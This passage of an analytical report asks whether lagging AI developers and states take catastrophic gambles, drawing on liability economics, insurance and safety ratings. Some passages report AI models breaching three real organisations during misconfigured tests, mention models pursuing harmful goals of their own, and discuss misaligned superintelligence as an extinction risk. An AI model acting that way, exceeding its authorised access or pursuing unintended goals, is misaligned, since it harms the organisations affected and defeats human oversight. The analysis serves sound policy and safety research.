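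That reply is strong when a state is ahead or level, because racing could turn a good position into a catastrophe, but weaker when the state expects to lose. If losing control were exactly as bad as losing to the rival, enmity would be 1, and the laggard should take any gamble that gave it a chance of winning. To persuade it to stop racing, critics have to show that losing control would be much worse than defeat, or that holding back would not make defeat certain.

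Rendall and colleagues make the first argument when they say that a misaligned superintelligence, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could cause human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise notes that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. An official who put enmity at 0.01 would refuse even a 1% risk in the example above. But officials might disagree about this comparison, particularly if they expected a rival's victory to bring a permanent, hostile dictatorship.

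Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the loser would be at the winner's mercy. A small lead in AI might not bring military dominance, and a lagging state might steal the leader's systems or sabotage its data centres. These possibilities give the laggard a reason to wait. If holding back left a 20% chance of escaping defeat, a state with an enmity of 0.5 would accept a risk of only 10% in the example, down from 30%. But sabotage could also start a war, so these options do not make the race safe.

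The other reason that holding back might not mean defeat is that the rival might hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

They argue that mutual racing is so dangerous that its value should be 1, not 2. Changing that number alone does not solve the dilemma, because racing still beats holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. They also argue that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race, so a state cannot count on racing alone and getting 4. They are unsure what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

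Katzke and Futerman instead call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, but may race if it fears the other will. If racing alone were worth only 2 in the table, a state that trusted its rival would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A laggard has less reason to trust the leader if the leader is close to winning and would gain little by waiting.

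Governments have accepted some risk of catastrophe before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that a mistake lower in the chain of command could start a war. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some of his colleagues stayed uneasy until the first test in July 1945, even after calculations had shown that ignition was very unlikely.

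None of these cases shows officials knowingly accepting a double-digit risk of extinction because they were losing. The United States had the stronger nuclear forces in the 1950s and in 1962, and Germany had already surrendered when the Americans tested their bomb. The cases are better evidence that rivalry makes governments accept danger, whoever is ahead. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's development of tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, may be an example of a state taking more risk because it fears falling behind. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

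Officials might also take a large risk without realizing it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. In the earlier example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.7 waits because the risk of disaster is 11%. If its officials mistakenly thought the risk was only 5%, they would deploy, since 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.056, which is more than 0.05.

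## Is a lagging AI developer shielded from the downside?

A lawsuit can take from a company only what the company owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm a court holds it responsible for. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm ignores any liability beyond its assets. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will take only as much care as if the harm could not exceed $30,000. AI developers' assets vary enormously, so some laggards have this protection and others have very little.

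### A precaution worth buying

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer can halve that chance by spending $1 billion on safety. That would cut the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the spending is well worth it for society.

A developer worth $1,000 billion that must pay for all the harm it causes makes the same saving, so it buys the precaution. A developer worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion. The precaution lowers its expected liability from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, and it will not spend $1 billion to save $0.1 billion. The precaution breaks even for a developer worth $200 billion. A developer that could not pay for the whole disaster may therefore still have enough at stake to buy this precaution.

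Judgment-proof firms also take on too many risky projects. If releasing the system would earn the developer $3 billion, society would be better off without it, because even the careful version would cost $3.5 billion ($1 billion in precautions and $2.5 billion in expected harm). The developer worth $1,000 billion would not release it, but the one worth $20 billion would release the careless version and expect to keep $2.8 billion.

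These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under this rule, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability. In the example, the break-even worth falls to $100 billion. The developer worth $20 billion still does not pay for the precaution, since it would save only $0.2 billion. The rule's drawback is that the richest developer would now release the system, because it would not have to pay for the remaining harm once it had paid for the precaution.

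Now suppose the developer worth $20 billion also expects future profits worth $300 billion, which it would lose if a disaster bankrupted it. The precaution then protects $320 billion and is worth $1.6 billion to the developer, so the developer buys it. If the developer later falls so far behind that it has only a one-in-ten chance of earning those profits, their expected value drops to $30 billion. The precaution now protects only $50 billion and is worth $0.25 billion, so the developer stops buying it, although its assets and legal liability have not changed.

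*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which examines whether insurers could make AI developers more careful, reports that a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) gives a similar result. If the main threat to a firm is a huge legal bill, it may take even more care than society would want in order to survive, but if the main threat is commercial failure, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending money on safety makes that failure more likely.

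Trout also cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental damage. Other studies it cites found that firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These low-margin studies fit the prediction about struggling firms, but a shortage of cash could produce the same pattern even if nothing shielded the firms from the downside.

### Start-ups, rich parents and highly valued leaders

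Trout asked which AI developers a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, choosing that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were very unlikely to go bankrupt, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He found bankruptcy plausible for many of the start-ups. Among start-ups, Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million in 2025, and Cohere had about $100 million.

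He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, and their finances have changed since. He put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion and Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. By September 2026 OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in another Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. A $20 billion bill would be less than four months of that revenue, though much of it is already committed to costs.

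A company's valuation is the price investors put on its future profits. A disaster could wipe out much of that value overnight, so victims can't rely on it for compensation. Trout points out that OpenAI might meet a large claim by raising more capital, but investors might instead try to get their money out, which could force it into bankruptcy. Its victims would then go partly unpaid.

But the owners would have lost the valuation too, so an inability to pay victims does not mean that the owners have little to lose. Applying the earlier precaution to some invented developers shows the difference:

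| Developer | Most its owners could lose | Value of the precaution to them | Spends $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $5 billion and little hope of catching up | $5 billion | $0.025 billion | No |
| Lagging unit of a parent worth $1,000 billion, with the parent liable | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| The same unit as a separate company with $20 billion, with the parent not liable | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
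| Leader with $40 billion in assets and a valuation of $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion | $7 billion | Yes |

The start-up is both behind and shielded from the downside, so it most resembles the insolvent bank. But it may not be able to afford to build the most dangerous systems. Training costs have risen so far that a developer at the frontier usually needs rich backers, who have a lot to lose. A poorly funded developer that has fallen behind is a greater danger if it can cause serious harm with a cheaper system.

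Whether a rich company's lagging unit is shielded depends on how the company is organised. A parent is a shareholder in its subsidiary, so limited liability normally protects it from the subsidiary's debts, though courts sometimes remove this protection ("piercing the corporate veil"). *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that making a holding company or lender liable improves care most directly when it can observe what the smaller firm does. A parent that cannot judge its AI unit's safety work may therefore have $500 billion at stake and still fail to insist on the precaution.

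The highly valued leader has the strongest reason to avoid a disaster, but it depends on investors who expect it to keep winning. If buying the precaution delayed a product and added one percentage point to the chance that investors abandoned the company, the expected cost would be $14 billion, twice what the precaution is worth to the owners. The race would then lead the company to skip the precaution, even though its owners would lose heavily in a disaster.

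Leaders and rich laggards may also expect a government rescue. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and that they rarely charge for this protection. If a rich company expected a rescue to save its shareholders' stake, it would worry less about losses, somewhat like the start-up.

### Who inside the company bears the loss?

Shareholders, executives and staff are protected from the downside in different ways. Limited liability protects a shareholder with a small stake in many companies much better than one with a fortune in a single developer.

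Executives may own shares too, but they are also protected because they may leave before an accident happens. Trout observes that managers usually hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If an accident is equally likely to happen in any of the next 20 years, a manager who leaves after four has an 80% chance of being gone before it does. The head of a lagging unit may be more immediately worried that the parent company will close the unit. Like the manager of the insolvent bank, that person could favour a gamble that the owners would refuse.

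Employees would lose their shares and some income in a bankruptcy, but perhaps not their careers, because they can take their skills elsewhere. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, unless the board resigned. If employees left, victims would also have less to claim, since a start-up's value lies largely in its people.

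Penalties on the decision-makers themselves can deter recklessness even when the company has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The New England bankers with less of their household's wealth at risk ran riskier banks, which suggests that personal exposure matters. Shavell adds that fear of prison may deter people who have too little money to be deterred by a lawsuit, though imprisonment is costly for society.

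### A disaster that nobody survives

Limited liability caps what people owe, so it doesn't protect them from a disaster that kills them. An executive at the poorest start-up would lose as much in human extinction as an executive at the richest leading developer. If either knowingly risks extinction, it must be for some reason other than limited liability.

The leaders of AI companies may not believe in the risk, though that is hard to reconcile with some of their public statements. Trout cites a 2023 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. They could still believe that AI in general is very dangerous but that their own system is not. They may also value victory very highly, like officials who fear defeat almost as much as disaster. Trout thinks we should assume that the industry's leaders believe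 the winner will decide humanity's fate.

They may also think that a rival will run the risk anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds its model on this belief. In the earlier example, the first to deploy wins 100 unless there is a disaster, which has a 20% probability and in which everyone loses 1,000. Going second is worth −200, while going first is worth −120, or −130 if deploying also costs 10. A competitor that expects its rival to deploy therefore still prefers to go first. If the prize is V, going first is better than going second when 0.8V exceeds the cost of 10, so V must be above 12.5. Going first is better than nobody deploying only when 0.8V exceeds 210, the expected disaster loss plus the cost of deploying, so V must be above 262.5. Between these two values of V, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy even though each would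 be better off if nobody did.

A worse disaster makes this region larger. If each competitor loses 2,000 in the disaster instead of 1,000, the upper figure rises to 512.5, but the lower one stays at 12.5 because of the cancellation effect.

The pressure to deploy first is stronger when each competitor thinks its own system is safer, even though at most one of them can be right. Suppose a developer puts the risk of disaster at 20% if it deploys first and 40% if its rival does. Going first is still worth −130, but going second is now worth −400. The developer would deploy first even if the prize were zero, because it thinks it is preventing a more dangerous deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

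None of this depends on being behind, since the basic model has two identical competitors. The paper also argues informally that a leader has time to work on safety if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy, but that a laggard may release an unsafe system first if it learns that its rival is about to deploy.

A competitor is better off waiting if letting its rival go first makes a disaster much less likely. This is true for a laggard that knows its system is much less reliable than its rival's, so the model explains a rush between close rivals better than a desperate attempt by such a laggard to go first.

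### Making the developer pay in advance

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that private liability, which does not cancel out, can deter developers even from an existential gamble. In the example with a prize of 100, if a developer had to pay a penalty of 350 when its system proved unsafe, going first would be worth −200, the same as going second. To make the developer wait until deployment benefits the two competitors as a whole, the penalty must be 2,000, the combined cost of the disaster to them.

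Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so the paper proposes that a developer place money with an independent custodian before deploying. The developer would lose that money if it deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

This changes the size of the penalty as well as its timing. In the example, the penalty must be 350 to deter the developer if there is only a 20% chance of paying it, but only 70 if the developer is certain to pay. The paper's formula uses the uncertain penalty, so it overstates the deposit needed if an uncertified developer would always lose it.

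Even so, the deposit works only if some authority can hold the money, judge the system's safety and stop a developer from deploying without paying. The paper assumes such an authority exists. A laggard protected by a hostile government could ignore the authority, and the deposit would not deter a laggard too poor to pay it unless the authority could block the release of its system. The paper concedes that no company or state could afford a deposit equal to the cost of global ruin, and that a developer might treat a smaller one as the price of total dominance.

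It therefore suggests sharing the prize as well. If the loser in the example received just under 44% of the winner's 100, going first and going second would be equally good without any penalty. Sharing the prize could also help with a laggard that has no assets to take, because it makes losing less painful, whereas liability makes an unsafe win less attractive.

### Insurance and proof of funds

For disasters that people survive, a government could require a developer to hold insurance or show that it has enough assets before it deploys. Judgment-proof firms seldom want much insurance, because much of the premium covers harm that they would otherwise leave to the victims. The developer worth $20 billion would pay about $5 billion to insure against the $500 billion disaster, and $4.8 billion of that would cover losses it could not have paid itself.

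Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay that cost up front. If the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution, taking it would cut the premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the developer would spend the $1 billion to take it. The developer would not release a system that earned only $3 billion, because the precaution and the premium would together cost $3.5 billion.

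Shavell shows that the result changes if the insurer cannot observe care. The premium is then the same however careful the developer is, and a fully insured developer no longer loses even its own $20 billion in a disaster, so it has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. The premium might still lead it to cancel the unprofitable release, but if it went ahead, it would skip the precaution.

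Requiring proof of funds avoids this problem because the developer's own money stays at risk. A requirement of $200 billion would exclude every developer too poor to buy the precaution in the example. It would also exclude developers whose systems were worth having despite the risk, and it would protect rich companies from competition. Trout adds that a firm just above the required level would be closer to being shut down. A lagging firm in that position might gamble to stay in business, like the solvent bank facing early closure.

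The larger problem is that nobody sells enough insurance. If the developer worth $20 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together have about $40 billion at stake, and the precaution would be worth about $0.2 billion to them, still far less than it costs. A mandate of that size would encourage cheap precautions but not this one. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and he regards extinction as uninsurable. He suggests that insuring against smaller catastrophes might still reduce the risk of larger ones if both have the same causes.

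He also expects insurers to do more than charge premiums. They can refuse cover, inspect a developer's practices and pay for safety research that competing firms would rather leave to each other. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk. Insurers may not be able to judge the safety of a new kind of AI system well enough to set fair premiums.

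Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem at the largest developers. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not. The earlier tournament gives a reason to take his guess seriously. In it, fully priced insurance would put the shielded laggard in the same position as the fully liable one, which refused the gamble when the prize was small but took it when the prize was large enough.

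## Have lagging AI developers and states abandoned caution?

AI developers that are behind generally have worse safety ratings than the leaders, as one would expect if falling behind made them gamble. But the leaders have also weakened their safety promises, and the laggards neglect some safety measures even though skipping them would not help them catch up.

A developer may neglect safety for several reasons. A developer that is gambling for resurrection should become more careful if it catches up. A developer in a hurry would cut safety for speed even if it were ahead. One that doesn't care about safety would neglect it even when doing so brought no advantage, and one that underestimates the danger would take more care if it saw better evidence.

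### Safety ratings and rank

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates nine companies on evidence up to early June 2026. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows each company's overall score, its scores in two of those areas, and its rough position in the race.

| Developer | Position | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
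|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Front | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | Front | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Front | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | Behind | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | Behind | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Behind | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | Behind | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Behind | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Behind | 0.33 | F | F | No |

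The three leaders' safety scores average 2.32, and the other six developers' scores average 0.75. If capability and safety were unrelated, the leaders would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. Meta and xAI are the hardest to classify as leading or lagging, but if xAI were counted as a fourth leader, the leaders would still average 1.90 and the rest 0.77.

This doesn't show that falling behind made any company less careful. Nine companies is a small sample, and they also differ in wealth, home country and openness. All three leaders answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, but four of the other six did not. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

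The gap is smaller in grades that depend less on disclosure. The grades for current harms rely heavily on reported incidents and on benchmark tests, which outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, but both earned a C− for current harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta.

A company's position in the AI race also doesn't explain how its safety rating has changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same three leaders and everyone else. Over the next half-year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though both were behind in the race. A better test would follow each company as it gained or lost ground, as Genakos and Pagliero did with weightlifters, but the index has had only four editions since November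 2024.

### Testing before release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish results. They also test versions that do not refuse harmful requests, which better shows what a determined misuser could achieve. Anthropic also publishes general assessments of the risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own.

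The Future of Life Institute placed Meta just behind the leaders and found little to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI had published some results, but one reviewer found "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

xAI is the most plausible gambler of the nine. Its testing is thin, and nothing in its safety framework connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. But its failing grade for current harms came partly from reports that people had used Grok, its chatbot, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. Weak filters on images do little to help a company build the most capable model. They suggest indifference, or haste to attract users. Evidence of a gamble would be internal records showing that managers understood a risk and accepted it because they had fallen behind.

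Mistral may have a different view of the danger. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from the most advanced AI. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. If Mistral sincerely thinks the risk is small, it isn't knowingly taking a bad bet. It should start testing more if a comparable model causes serious harm.

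The leaders leave gaps in their testing too. For the models in the index, none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that external testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A company can save time this way whether it is ahead or behind.

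Governments also watch the leaders more closely. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. A lagging company with a weaker model may get no such request and so look less cautious. As with closely supervised banks, when a company is cautious because a government asked it to be, we learn little about what it would do on its own.

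### Delays and accidents at the front

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to Mythos, then its most powerful model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next model, usually the first stage of development, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to better align the model with human values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend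 the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a broader step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Tournament theory predicts that a leader will be cautious, but this delay may not have hurt Anthropic's chances much. In Gan's contest model, a six-week delay would lower a laboratory's chance of winning by only about 3 percentage points if it were level with a single rival. Amodei, however, considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic kept to the delay after a rival had overtaken it, that would be better evidence that its caution doesn't depend on its rank.

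Leading developers have had serious accidents too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, passes on a critic's complaint that Anthropic sent Congress a letter telling it to see such incidents as the result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after using OpenAI's chatbot, is suing the company and alleges that it removed safeguards over time.

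Counting such cases would not show whether leaders are less careful than laggards, because more capable models can do more damage when something goes wrong and companies differ in how much they disclose. The break-ins also don't look like a gamble, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from them. They could be evidence of haste if staff had skipped checks to finish the tests sooner, but calling them a gamble would also require knowing that managers had recognised the danger and accepted it for fear of losing.

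The allegation against OpenAI requires different evidence. If OpenAI removed safeguards to keep users from moving to a rival, that would suggest competitive pressure. If it thought the safeguards were unnecessary, it may have misjudged the risk.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies require less of them when their rivals are careless. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically allowed it to do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

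The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes some commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
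| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Yes, until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic has no significant lead, and at least one of these competitors cannot make that argument or the evidence is unclear | No |

The policy therefore requires the least of Anthropic when it is level with or behind a careless rival, though it does not require Anthropic to be careless too. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it plans to maintain certain protections, such as those against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

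Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead, as one might expect of a company preparing to gamble, but Anthropic gives a different reason. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

That argument works only if Anthropic makes its rivals safer by staying in the race. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and Anthropic's would add an independent 2%. The combined risk is 11.8%. Anthropic would have to reduce the rival's risk to about 8.2%, perhaps by sharing its safety research, just to bring the total back to 10%. Racing would not be a gamble if Anthropic expected to do this, but it would be if Anthropic expected to raise the total risk and continued because it could not accept losing.

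OpenAI's provision depends on what a rival releases and not on who is ahead. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First, though, it must:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
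- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework includes a provision that OpenAI could use to lower its standards in response to a reckless, lagging competitor, even while OpenAI was ahead.

The third condition should prevent a gamble, but OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers. Small increases also add up across developers. If each of five developers accepted an extra, independent 1% risk, the combined extra risk would be 4.9%.

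Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies retreating therefore include three leaders and one laggard, which suggests that rivalry affects companies whatever their rank. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* gives an example from early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut back its use of the models. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

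Leaders can also fear falling behind. One criticism of Anthropic that thezvi discusses concerns its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even while it is first. It is gambling only if it would accept bad odds to avoid coming second.

### Catching up by copying

A laggard may not need to gamble if it can copy the leader. It can build on an open model, whose developer has published the weights, or use published methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them. It can also train its own model on a leading model's answers to large numbers of questions, a technique known as distillation.

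Mathur reports that in late 2026 Amodei estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so he is not a neutral observer. A single figure also leaves out differences between companies and kinds of task.

Even a modest chance of catching up can make waiting worthwhile. In the earlier race between states, a very hostile laggard (enmity 0.9) deployed a system with an 11% risk of disaster because waiting meant certain defeat. If copying gave it a 13% chance of escaping defeat, and a failed attempt left that chance unchanged, the laggard would do better to wait.

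Copying usually leaves a laggard some distance behind, because it can't copy a system that nobody has built. That may not matter to a company whose customers want a cheap AI model that is nearly as good as the best. But if the first developer to build superintelligence wins everything, copying may only bring the laggard close enough that a gamble might succeed. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard can be more dangerous at that point than when it was further behind.

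Copying can also spread capability without the leader's safeguards. Anthropic screens what people ask its models and what the models answer, controls who gets exemptions, and monitors attempts to bypass its protections. It runs these safeguards itself, so a rival that trains on its models' answers does not acquire them. Anyone can modify a downloaded copy of an open model, and the developer cannot recall it.

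A copier may leave out safeguards for reasons other than gambling. If the safeguards would have cost little and taken a few days, leaving them out would hardly have helped it catch up, so it more likely was indifferent or thought the risk was low. Haste or a gamble becomes more plausible if the safeguards would have delayed it by months in a close race.

Leaders can make copying harder by limiting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Its November delay was partly meant to make its weights and methods harder to steal. Such measures slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they also make it harder for a laggard to catch up by copying instead of gambling. If the laggard in the example had only a 5% chance of escaping defeat through copying, it would deploy.

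### China behind, the United States ahead

China's published plans do not look like a desperate attempt to build AGI first. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop general AI but does not commit to any of them. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) likewise describes China as relying on scale, speed and real-world adoption while the United States pursues breakthroughs.

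A state gambling on AGI would probably concentrate its scarce advanced chips on a few ambitious projects. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to do this. Chinese policymakers tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, technologies a country could benefit greatly from without developing them first. If they expect AI to be similar, coming second would still be worth a lot, so they would have little reason to gamble.

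Official plans could conceal a secret programme, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. But their companies have invested far less than their American rivals. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This could mean that Chinese companies are pursuing a different goal, or that they can't afford to compete for the same one. If they began to gamble, we would expect them to take on more long shots and drop precautions specifically to finish sooner.

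The low safety ratings of Chinese companies are also poor evidence that their government has abandoned caution. China regulates AI through national laws, local rules and technical standards. The Future of Life Institute says that the companies' ratings largely reflect this regulation rather than safety leadership of their own. It criticises their "complete passivity" in leaving extreme risks to the government. A company that waits for instructions is not gambling, whether it is indifferent to those risks or trusts officials to deal with them.

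Amodei estimates that the United States is ahead, yet its companies and officials often cite fear of losing as a reason to remove restrictions. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

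Developers in the lead can fear losing if they think their lead is fragile, but this fear is also useful to lobbyists. OpenAI mentioned China in every proposal it submitted for Trump's AI plan, including one to loosen copyright restrictions, according to Transformer. A company that sincerely fears losing should support measures it believes would preserve the lead, even if they reduce its profits. But companies disagree about which measures would preserve it. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

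The US government has also slowed one of its own leading companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The order used export-control rules, so officials may have wanted to keep the model away from rivals as well as to prevent accidents. If they mainly wanted to protect the American lead, they could have let Americans keep using the model, but concern about the model itself would have been a reason to restrict it at home too.

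American talk of a race may also affect what China does. The first line of Trump's 2025 AI plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. If Chinese officials came to believe that only one country could win, they would have more reason to gamble.
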